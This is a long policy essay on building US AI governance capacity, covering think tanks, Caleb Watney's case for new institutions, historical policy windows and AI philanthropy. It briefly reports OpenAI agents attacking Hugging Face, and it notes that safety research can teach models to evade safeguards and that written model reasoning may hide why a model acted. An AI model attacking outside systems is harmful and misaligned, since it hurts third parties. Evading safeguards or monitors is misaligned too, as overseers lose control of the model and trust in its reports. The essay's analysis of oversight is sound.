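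In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, the security scholar Amy Zegart agrees that the government was "taken by surprise". But Chau recalls only the conversations he heard, so his account can't show that no think tank was watching. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, explained the company's rise for the Carnegie Endowment on 28 January, while markets were still in turmoil. They could hardly have done so that quickly without already knowing something about Chinese AI. That knowledge may have existed in Washington without reaching the people who needed it.

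The way think tanks choose subjects could produce such a gap. A group that picks subjects where it can make progress now will tend to follow the issues officials already discuss, and in 2024 few officials were discussing DeepSeek. The Institute for Progress counters this tendency by preferring neglected subjects, but a researcher who chooses subjects that are too neglected will have no officials to brief.

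Chau adds that after the shock, Washington kept discussing export controls and infrastructure much as it had before. That could be groupthink, or analysts may have considered DeepSeek and still thought these policies were right. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony about the company to a House subcommittee, Allen spoke for himself and not for CSIS or any former employer, since CSIS lets its experts voice their own views. Searching think tanks' 2024 publications for mentions of DeepSeek would test Chau's claim better than relying on anyone's memory.

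### Whether think tanks displace voters

Hammond's main complaint is that think tanks have taken over work that parties with real members used to do. Their donors come from a narrow social class and do not face elections. He borrows the political scientist Theda Skocpol's phrase "associations without members" for groups that speak for people who never joined them. Citing another political scientist, Steven Teles, he argues that such groups pushed the left towards social policies and the right towards economic policies that many of each side's voters did not want. Hammond himself works for a think tank.

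X-Labs is a good example of the problem. Watney recommended flexible contracts partly because agencies could use them without "specific action from Congress". Voters had no say on a programme worth up to $1.5 billion, and the administration dismissed all 22 members of NSF's governing board in April 2026, before the labs received any money. But an elected Congress had given NSF the power to sign such contracts and can still refuse to fund the programme. Watney also published his proposal under his own name, so opponents could read it and reply.

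Removing think tanks would not bring back mass parties or give Congress enough staff, and aides would probably depend more on company lobbyists. Hiring more congressional staff would answer Hammond's objection better, because members could then question a think tank's proposal instead of just adopting it. The objection is strongest when only one side of an issue can afford analysts, which may be happening with AI and jobs.

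### What AI can take over

Watney and Bodach also discussed whether AI will replace the think tank or only "the parts that weren't working anyway". An aide with a chatbot has little use for a think tank paper that only summarises research, compares two bills or calculates a programme's cost from stated assumptions. The aide can also ask the chatbot for the best objections to a proposal before meeting its author, which makes it harder for a persuasive author to win support for a weak plan.

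AI could have written much of the X-Labs paper. It would have had more trouble persuading a science agency to take the risk, because the agency's decision depended partly on whether officials trusted the people asking. Someone also has to take responsibility for an estimate when an opponent finds a mistake in it.

Cheaper analysis could help a union or a small charity that has never been able to afford policy staff, but it will also let every organisation send in more proposals. If the next request for ideas brings in 47,000 recommendations instead of 4,700, officials may use AI to sort them or simply listen to the people they already know. If they do the latter, personal connections would become even more valuable and newcomers would gain little from their better papers.

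## The argument for founding new organisations now

Caleb Watney, who proposed X-Labs, now runs public policy at Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 he argued in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the country needs new institutions for AI before anyone knows exactly what they will face. The title comes from a 1955 essay on nuclear weapons and climate engineering by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann thought that bans would fail because the technologies' useful and harmful sides were too closely linked, and that governments could only keep making sensible choices as events unfolded. Watney was recruiting grantmakers and founders at the time, and he ends by inviting readers to apply.

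### The argument step by step

Watney does not number his points, but his argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance or which dangers will come first.
2. Large policy changes tend to come in short, unpredictable windows.
3. When a window opens, lawmakers use whatever proposals and experts are at hand.
4. Drafting good proposals, training people and earning officials' trust takes years.
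5. The institutions, people and drafted laws therefore have to exist before the window opens.

For the first step, Watney gives an example from AI safety research. Two or three years ago, most researchers in the field wanted to include their own work in the text that models learn from, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this work should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law based on the earlier consensus might have required developers to include it.

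Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example of how quickly a fixed legal threshold can go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model reportedly cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research.

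The first step is hard to dispute, but it also makes founding organisations riskier, because a centre that studies biological weapons will be little help if the first shock is mass unemployment. Watney therefore favours institutions that would be useful in many futures, such as a well-funded CAISI.

### Why policy stays still and then jumps

The second step draws on punctuated equilibrium, a theory that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s. They took the name from palaeontologists who thought that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that Congress and the president can attend to only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to small groups of specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups.

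Sometimes a single interest dominates such a group, helped by a widely accepted view of the subject. Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical skill, for example, and the specialists could answer complaints with small adjustments. Then opponents drew attention to the dangers. In such cases, new committees, courts and states get involved, and each newcomer attracts more attention and makes it easier for the next to join. Public interest eventually fades, but the new rules and agencies usually remain.

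Federal crime policy changed this way in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings increased together, and Congress passed a major crime law in 1968. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot say which of the three trends mattered most, because each reinforced the others.

They also examined yearly changes in 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. There were more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than in the bell curve they would expect if the government adjusted steadily to events. Other researchers found the same pattern in American states and several European countries.

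The theory supports Watney's second step, with two qualifications. A window can open without a disaster, since pressure can build slowly until a minor event sets off a large change. The theory also treats the jumps as a sign that a government adapts poorly. One cited study found that more bureaucratic school districts matched their spending to their finances more smoothly, presumably because they handled information better. Good institutions should therefore make windows less important, which may be a better reason to build them than the hope of using the next window.

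### Whether shocks bring reform

Public attention often produces no law. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators from both parties wrote a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers. It won 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed.

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested the idea more widely by comparing floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in each country's disaster policy over the next four years. Countries that had suffered more than usual improved their policies no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less. Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported some progress, so policy often improved without an unusual shock.

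This is a useful warning, though it does not refute Watney. Governments scored their own progress, and the study covered familiar dangers for which most countries already had plans. Governments might respond differently to a new kind of AI accident. The study also measured gradual progress on a five-point scale, which could miss a single large reform like the creation of NASA.

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was roughly the kind of shock Watney describes. It led to an executive order and export controls within about two months, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December. The opportunity to change policy arose in the executive branch, where officials could act without a bill.

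### What was ready in 1958, 2001 and 2008

Watney points out that the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The law was drafted after the launch. President Eisenhower sent Congress the bill in April 1958 and signed it in July. But the government already had the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, whose laboratories and roughly 8,000 staff became the core of NASA. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon less than eleven years after it opened. This example supports having skilled people in place before a crisis, but those people worked for an existing public body.

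The PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, is a better example of ready-made proposals. President Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department wrote the first draft, and Congress changed it substantially, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*. Some of the ideas predated the attacks. In the White House's *Fact Sheet on Administration Anti-Terrorism Proposals* (1996), President Clinton's staff had asked for it to be easier in criminal cases to use "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The 2001 act allowed them in foreign intelligence cases too.

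Having proposals ready helped Congress act quickly, but it also let members skip much of the scrutiny. Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, found that the Senate passed a first set of measures two days after the September 11 attacks, with about 30 minutes of debate. The Senate later limited debate on its main bill to four hours, and the two chambers never held a formal conference to settle their differences. One senator who supported the final bill still expected some provisions to "face difficult tests in the courts" (Congressional Record, 2001).

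Congress gave itself a chance to review the Patriot Act. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, according to the Department of Justice. That year Gonzales (2005), then attorney general, defended them to Congress, saying that many simply updated the law for new technology. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy* accepts that such claims are true but says they distract from the provisions that threaten civil liberties. Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006.

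An expiry date does not guarantee that Congress will catch a bad provision. The government later used one of the two provisions that Congress had extended, rather than made permanent, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. In June 2013 the privacy group EPIC told Congress that the surveillance court had no authority to order a phone company to hand over records of purely domestic calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the provision did not allow the programme, and Congress ended the programme that year.

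gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog series on AI policy after a crisis, adds two more cases. The Treasury had drafted a three-page plan to rescue the banks months before the financial collapse of 2008, and it became the basis for the $700 billion rescue law. The plan was to buy the banks' bad mortgage assets. Within weeks of the law's passage, the Treasury was buying shares in the banks instead, which it could do because Congress had written the law broadly. The flexible wording turned out to matter more than the original plan.

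The other case best supports Watney's argument. A commission that Congress had set up published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack of federal agencies became public. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. The commission had time to debate its ideas in advance, and Congress took more than a year after the hack to pass the law.

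These cases support the third step, but their proposals came from inside government or from a body that Congress had created. gabsherm acknowledges this for the three cases in the series. X-Labs shows that an outsider can shape a federal programme in ordinary times, but none of the four cases shows an outsider doing so in an emergency. All four ended in a law, so we can't tell from them how often a ready proposal fails, as the one after Sandy Hook did.

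### How long preparation takes

Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. The record of CAISI, which took 20 months to produce one chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, supports them. But Britain announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The effort had the prime minister's backing and generous funding from the start.

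The fourth step therefore holds for most bodies, though a determined leader can shorten the wait. It applies more to people than to documents, because an AI model can help a lawyer draft a bill in an afternoon but cannot speed up a security clearance or persuade a senator's aide to trust someone they don't know.

### What the new organisations would do

Watney's favourite example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and works entirely outside government. He wants several other kinds of institution, some of them public.

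| Institution | What it would do | Gap it would fill | Closest thing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for Congress | Explain AI trends and check how agencies use AI | Congress has no neutral office for technology | GAO's science team |
| Independent auditors | Assess the risks of models that companies release or use internally | Companies mostly judge their own models | METR and similar groups |
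| Technical reserve | Move engineers with clearances between AI companies and government | Hiring and vetting take months | US Tech Force |
| Capabilities observatory | Find out how far the best models can go in dangerous tasks | Testers with little computing power underestimate models | CAISI |
| Accident investigator | Work out what went wrong in accidents and near misses | Nobody impartial has the job | None |
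| Think tanks and journals | Help each political tradition decide what it thinks about AI | Few groups work on labour or from the left | The groups in the previous section |
| Research institutions | Develop defences and tools that companies neglect | Markets do not reward some useful work | X-Labs |

The observatory, the most unusual idea, would use large amounts of computing power to get the strongest models to attempt dangerous tasks under close control. Cheaper models may be able to do the same tasks a year or so later, so the results could give banks, hospitals and software companies time to prepare. But the observatory would also produce some of the most dangerous material in the world, and a small non-profit would struggle to protect it from foreign spies.

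The accident investigator would copy the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A private group could not force an AI company to hand over its records. When an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had to rely largely on what the two companies chose to disclose. The investigator would also need protection from the White House. gabsherm notes that the government dissolved a similar board for cyberattacks during an investigation.

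Watney suggests a technical way for Congress to oversee the executive branch. An agency's AI system may write out its reasoning as it works, and a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let a committee check facts about that record without reading it. The agency could then show that its system had followed a rule while keeping its work confidential. But the method could prove only what the record contains, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal why it acted.

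Private donors could start only some of these institutions. Congress would have to pay for its own staff and give an accident investigator its powers, and a reserve would need clearances from the government. Auditors, think tanks and some research groups could start with private money. An observatory could too, but only if AI companies let it test models with safeguards removed.

Watney also asks whether people could build technical bodies outside government and attach them to it later. He suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them try different approaches, much as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds rival solutions to one problem.

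### Where the capacity should be

Three related arguments are based on similar worries but differ on where to build the capacity. Winter and Bullock would build it mainly in federal agencies. They want the government to avoid strict rules for now while it prepares to regulate well if necessary. AI companies would report test results and security measures to the government, and outside auditors would check the companies' safety plans. Winter and Bullock also want more money for CAISI and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

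They would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on this. They argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is still worth paying for, because AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But that reasoning would justify almost any plausible programme and gives no way to choose between two. The government also has a limited supply of experts, and a wasteful project could take them away from a useful one.

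*AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in Asterisk, starts from the possibility that the executive branch will fail. It argues that AI policy should be able to survive a hostile or careless administration, as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. It proposes giving Congress its own technical advisers, perhaps by reviving OTA, and setting up a network of experts to help state attorneys general, courts and state regulators. Congress would write these arrangements into law so that a new president could not simply cancel them.

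A law protects a body less than the essay suggests. The law that created OTA is still in force, but the office has no funding. The essay would also base the network at the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman now helps lead President Trump's AI task force. But bodies not established by law are even more exposed. The America First Policy Institute notes that the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats lacks a statutory basis, as CAISI does.

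Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worries that government agencies will be too slow to use AI themselves. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* describes two risks. The government might become too weak to do its job, so Forethought wants private or foreign alternatives for some key government functions. Or a crisis might push agencies to adopt AI in a hurry, so Forethought also wants teams of experts ready to join them at short notice, with simple safeguards worked out in advance.

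The evidence on Forethought's starting point is mixed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that agencies' use of AI grew much faster over the past three years, but that a few large agencies account for most of it. Smaller agencies are therefore more likely to need emergency help. Winter and Bullock want Congress to let agencies borrow experts from AI companies as well, which current law does not allow.

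The three plans conflict most clearly over how much discretion agencies should have. Winter and Bullock want an agency to define "frontier model" so that it can update the definition quickly. The Asterisk author would worry that a president who disliked a company could have the agency redraw the definition to catch it. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, and they rely on Congress to supervise the agencies. Congress can only do that well if it has the technical staff that the Asterisk essay proposes.

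Forethought's backup bodies have a different weakness. Private testers can warn the public about a model, but they cannot make a company withdraw it. Winter and Bullock point out that a group of AI companies could write excellent safety standards and still have no way to enforce them on a company that refused to follow them. Emergency teams could strengthen the government instead of replacing it, but they would answer to the officials whose judgement worries the Asterisk author.

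That author admits that spreading authority can also slow down a good administration. In June 2026 a handful of officials took Claude Fable 5 off the market within a day. An independent review might have caught a mistake, but it would have taken longer, and the delay would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous.

Both essays nonetheless support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. It would protect employees who report a serious danger even if no company has broken a law. If the Labor Department failed to rule on a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. The bill would keep the agencies and the public better informed without requiring a new organisation.

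### Enlarging what exists or passing rules now

An existing organisation can often add a team faster than a founder can start a new organisation, because it already has accountants, offices and contacts in government. NASA grew quickly for the same reason. Expanding an existing organisation is therefore better for most technical research and for advice to Congress, where GAO already has scientists.

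A new body makes more sense where the work would give an existing one a conflict of interest. CAISI should not investigate an accident involving a model it had tested, because its own tests might have missed the problem. For a similar reason, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in the 1970s, after the board had depended on the department that regulates airlines. An auditor should likewise be separate from any think tank that campaigns for or against the companies being audited.

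Another option is to fund public bodies first. Watney sees essentially no downside to a well-funded CAISI and blames its small budget on inertia, competing priorities and a lack of political attention. Advocates can address all three. But a bigger budget would not protect CAISI from orders to stop publishing, like the one in June.

Winter and Bullock are sceptical of passing binding rules now, as some people would prefer. They think governments are bad at predicting technology and cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock also doubt that strict measures, such as a ban on building data centres, could realistically pass soon.

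The PATRIOT Act is a reason not to postpone all legislation, since a panicked Congress may pass a worse law than a calm one. Congress could start with rules that depend less on predicting the technology, such as the review procedure the government lacked when it blocked Claude Fable 5. It could also pass conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock favour, that take effect only if something specific happens, such as a model showing dangerous abilities on an agreed test. Such rules would still need competent testers, so they would add to the case for funding CAISI.

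### Objections to building outside government

Private bodies could give Congress an excuse not to build public ones. The worry about free fellows applies here too, since a free testing institute could weaken the case for CAISI's budget. Winter and Bullock reply that private oversight still needs a capable government. They examined the two best-known proposals for private AI regulation, and both depend on a well-resourced public office to license the regulators and remove bad ones.

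Attaching private bodies to the government later, as Watney suggests, would be difficult because their staff would have to go through federal hiring and might take large pay cuts. An agency would probably contract with the organisation instead, which would keep the expertise available but leave the government dependent on an outsider. Philanthropy can still lead to public funding, as the history of X-Labs shows. However, those labs do research that the government can buy, while officials have to make emergency decisions about models themselves.

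New groups also lack trust. gabsherm says that members of Congress listen to people they already know before outside experts, and counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. A new policy group might take several years to build the relationships that companies already have. Hiring people whom aides know can shorten this time, but does little to bring in new views.

Technical groups can earn trust more easily. METR became an independent organisation only in 2023, and people with very different views on AI policy now use its measurements. Outsiders can check its published methods, so they do not have to share its politics or know its staff to rely on its results. A new auditor could earn trust the same way if companies let it publish.

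New organisations may also arrive too late. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin a continuing cycle of self-improvement within 12 to 24 months of July 2026. If a testing centre opened in January 2027 and took as long to produce its first benchmark as CAISI and Scale did, it would publish in September 2028, after that period ended.

Watney answers that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. He also doubts that anybody can predict AI's timetable, and progress may be slower than the researchers think. Governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the ban was still worth having. But unlike an extinguisher, a new organisation isn't ready to use at once, because it first has to find staff. If the researchers are right, money will do more good at CAISI, METR and GAO, which already have people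 who can do the work. The case for new organisations therefore depends mainly on progress being slower, and it looks strongest for jobs that nobody does now, such as investigating accidents.

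## Who would pay for new organisations and what the money brings with it

Private donors would have to pay for most of the auditors, think tanks and research groups that Watney wants, at least at first. The most established is Coefficient Giving, where he now works. The founders and staff of AI companies may soon give much more, and they have a financial interest in how the government regulates AI.

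### Coefficient Giving's money

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Coefficient Giving under another name in 2011. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from their fortune, and it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient's US AI policy grants until this summer, expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from the couple's foundation alone (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Only part of the AI money goes to policy. His estimate may also prove too high, because roughly another $1 billion of the year's total is a one-off increase for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and Coefficient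 also pays for work on housing, science and farm animals.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a separate US AI policy team under Watney, based in Washington. The job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, says the team will strengthen existing groups, help start new ones and support coalitions that can survive a change of government. Coefficient expects each new grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

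Coefficient also funds or has funded several organisations that supply evidence about policy capacity, including the news site Transformer, the magazine Asterisk and the Institute for Progress, which produced the $84 million estimate for CAISI. The institute's estimate and Transformer's reporting may still be right, but the three are not independent sources when they agree that the government needs more technical staff.

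Watney will oversee grants in a field where his former institute raises money. When Coefficient Giving announced his appointment, it did not say whether he would stay out of decisions about the institute.

### How a grant becomes an organisation

Coefficient Giving held an open call for AI governance projects until January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, applicants began with a form that took less than an hour and usually heard back within three weeks. Grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, enough to fund anything from a single researcher to a small team.

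Coefficient has since put more effort into starting organisations. Its staff look for work that nobody is doing, recruit a founder and help that person set up quickly. Muehlhauser lists dozens of projects he wants to see, including more specialised auditors and a scorecard of AI companies. Starting organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and he says Coefficient closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

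Funders can also pay another group to find founders. Kairos, which brings people into AI safety, received a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient and will spend part of it incubating new organisations.

Redwood Research is an example of what such funding can produce. Coefficient helped it get started and gave it about $36.6 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Philanthropic funding had put skilled investigators in place before anyone knew what they would investigate, much as Watney recommends, but they had access only because OpenAI invited them.

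### Funders with other aims

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. One of its main funding areas is resilience to AI's dangers, which overlaps with Coefficient's work. The smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary advisers, who investigate applicants for a month or two and then recommend grants to many of the same safety groups.

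Other donors want lighter or more uniform rules. Leading the Future, a political committee, has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). In January a group of free-market organisations asked Congress for a temporary preemption law to override state AI laws (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

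Industry money also pays for access to congressional staff. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, found that a dozen aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Some of the aides were helping to draft the federal AI bill.

### How much AI wealth could add

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. The lower figure assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees give away 10 per cent a year of their roughly $370 billion in charitable assets. The higher figure requires the companies' valuations to double and the donors to give faster, at about 13.5 per cent a year if the assets doubled to $740 billion.

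Critics think 10 per cent is far too high. In Asterisk's July debate, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said wealthy people have tended to give 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, puts the rate for the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2 per cent, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*. At Reich's rates, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year.

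The critics' figures measure how much of their fortunes rich people give away, while Ransohoff's measures how quickly donors spend money meant for charity. A private foundation must pay out 5 per cent a year. Much of the rest may go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. These funds pay out about a fifth to a quarter of their assets each year on average, but Allardice and Goldberg (2026) note in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that much of this goes from one fund to another. No law requires the funds to pay out anything, and the firms that run them usually earn fees on the money that stays in.

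Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that about half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he expects to become a private foundation. A middle estimate of total giving is about $11.5 billion a year, if the foundation gave 5 per cent of its half and the other donors gave 1.2 per cent of theirs. The foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of its half, so even this estimate assumes that its giving will increase considerably.

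Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised the total on paper. The company sold shares at $83 each and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45 per cent above the sale price. If the Anthropic half of Ransohoff's $370 billion was right at $83 a share, that half had grown from $185 billion to about $268 billion by 4 December, and the total to about $450 billion. If she had assumed a lower price in May, which seems likely, the total would be higher still. But the shares had fallen below $83 within a week of the sale, so the value of possible donations can change by tens of billions of dollars in days.

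Asterisk compares the expected wave of money to 5,000 Institutes for Progress. If the total is the $50 billion a year that people often quote from Ransohoff's essay, each institute would get about $10 million a year. The real institute lists 24 staff. If donors gave 1 per cent of the money to policy organisations, they would provide $500 million a year, enough for about 50 institutes at $10 million each.

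| Assumption, with $450 billion in assets | Total giving a year | 1% for policy | Organisations at $10 million | Staff at 24 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors give 1% | $4.5 billion | $45 million | 4 or 5 | 110 |
| Donors give 1.5% | $6.8 billion | $68 million | 7 | 160 |
| OpenAI Foundation 5%, others 1.2% | $12.4 billion | $124 million | 12 | 300 |
| Donors give 10% | $45 billion | $450 million | 45 | 1,080 |
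| Ransohoff's upper estimate | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100 | 2,400 |

The Foundation for American Innovation is a more expensive model, with published revenue of about $20 million in 2025 and just over 30 full-time staff. At its cost, $450 million would pay for about 22 organisations with a combined staff of about 675.

One per cent is probably too low for these donors, who know AI well and often worry about it. But at 10 per cent, the money would pay for two policy staff for every voting member of Congress. That is more than twice the number of analysts and lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, and all of them would work for organisations that private donors had chosen.

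### Whether people are scarcer than money

Muehlhauser argues that the field is short of grantmakers, the people who find and check projects. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and it extended its May deadline because too few had applied. He says that when it fails to fill a post, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

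At those rates, 5 to 15 grantmakers could distribute the $450 million in the table, so for US policy alone the shortage he describes amounts to about a dozen people. The shortage would be more serious across all AI safety work, where he says donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years.

A commenter who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five groups that could use another $10 million, including METR and Tarbell, which publishes Transformer. The commenter asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient needed more people to find places to spend money if those groups still needed it. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, that others could use the money well but not well enough to meet its standard, and that some were waiting for staff to review them. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost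 all of the five.

His reply is reasonable, but it shows that the shortage depends partly on Coefficient's own choices. A funder that accepted a lower standard or spent less time on each review could make grants faster with the same staff. It would also make more bad grants, and in politics a bad grant can harm others besides the organisation that receives it.

New organisations would also need staff, and here the evidence of a shortage is stronger. Plenty of people want this kind of work, as the competition for TechCongress places shows. An organisation can train a beginner in a year or two, but it can't quickly produce someone whom committee staff trust.

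Private organisations also compete with the government for staff. Coefficient's programme officers earn a salary of $255,500, slightly more than the 2025 cap on ordinary federal pay and bonuses combined. CAISI has money for only a few dozen posts, so 45 new think tanks could weaken it by recruiting its staff, even though many of them want to strengthen it.

### Whether existing non-profits could use the money

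Many charity leaders reject the idea that the money has nowhere to go. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), in *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, point to MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion to existing non-profits since 2019, mostly in large gifts without conditions. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90 per cent of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and expanded programmes, though this finding relies on the recipients' own accounts. Countryman-Quiroz runs a job-training charity and Simkoff sits on its board, so both have an interest in persuading donors to fund existing non-profits.

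The case is still convincing for charity as a whole. American giving is already about $600 billion a year and grew by $30 billion last year, according to *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*. One proposal in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a collection of blog posts, is to develop and deliver new vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people. A vaccine programme can usefully spend billions on doses and clinics.

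Policy work doesn't grow so easily, because a think tank with twice the staff still has to brief the same committee chairs. How much this matters depends on which giving rate is right. At the critics' rates, the policy share would be $45 million to $68 million a year. Existing groups could probably absorb all of it, since the Foundation for American Innovation alone increased its revenue by about $15 million in 2025. At 10 per cent, existing groups probably couldn't absorb it all, and donors would need new organisations or public bodies to support.

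### A foundation for NIST

Donors might do more good by supporting CAISI than by founding another think tank that asks Congress to fund it. The EPIC Act would make this easier by creating a non-profit foundation for NIST, through which companies, philanthropies and other partners could pay for projects that NIST struggles to run alone. The Institute for Progress suggests large fellowship programmes and partnerships with industry.

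Even with the foundation, CAISI would need congressional appropriations for its core work. The foundation could pay for a group of visiting engineers, for example, but CAISI would lose them if the donor lost interest after two years. Members introduced the bill in the last Congress and again in this one, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

A NIST foundation would also bring donors' conflicts of interest inside the government. Under the proposal, the foundation would welcome money from industry, and CAISI tests the industry's products. Anthropic has already promised CAISI computing power as part of its settlement over Fable 5. Developers could still pay for general training, but they should have no say in how CAISI tests their own models or who does the testing.

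### The campaign against the Great American AI Act

The money in the table would go to charities. Donors can also pay for advocacy and elections. Their influence there is more visible and has already divided people who worry about AI's dangers.

The Great American AI Act draft would impose new federal safety rules on developers of frontier models and, in return, bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group with links to the Public First network of political committees, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Trahan to drop the preemption of state law.

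The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this was a mistake. In *The Flood*, he admits that he liked the draft but doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more that other politicians may conclude that proposing a compromise on AI safety will bring them hostile advertising. He describes one advertisement that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children, and says the campaign did not address the draft's safety benefits.

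The timing explains part of that omission. ARI announced the advertisements on a Monday, three days before Trahan and Obernolte released the draft. Trahan had said publicly that she was working on a preemption bill, but ARI could not have weighed safety provisions in an unpublished text. ARI opposed the draft after its release.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft preemption bill turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). He argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. In MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, Carson added that Congress could pass AI safeguards without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy.

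Opposition went well beyond ARI and its donors. More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties and 42 states signed a letter against the preemption provision, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but also opposed preemption. Industry and labour groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

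Leicht identifies two choices by safety groups behind the campaign. They waited because they thought they would get a better deal later, and they joined a broad alliance against an earlier attempt to block state AI laws. Child safety groups and trade unions in that alliance had little reason to give up state laws in return for rules about catastrophic risks.

Later events give the waiting strategy some support. By December Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. ARI's side has gained on preemption, but nobody has yet secured the federal rules Leicht hoped to get in exchange.

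### The election in New York's 12th district

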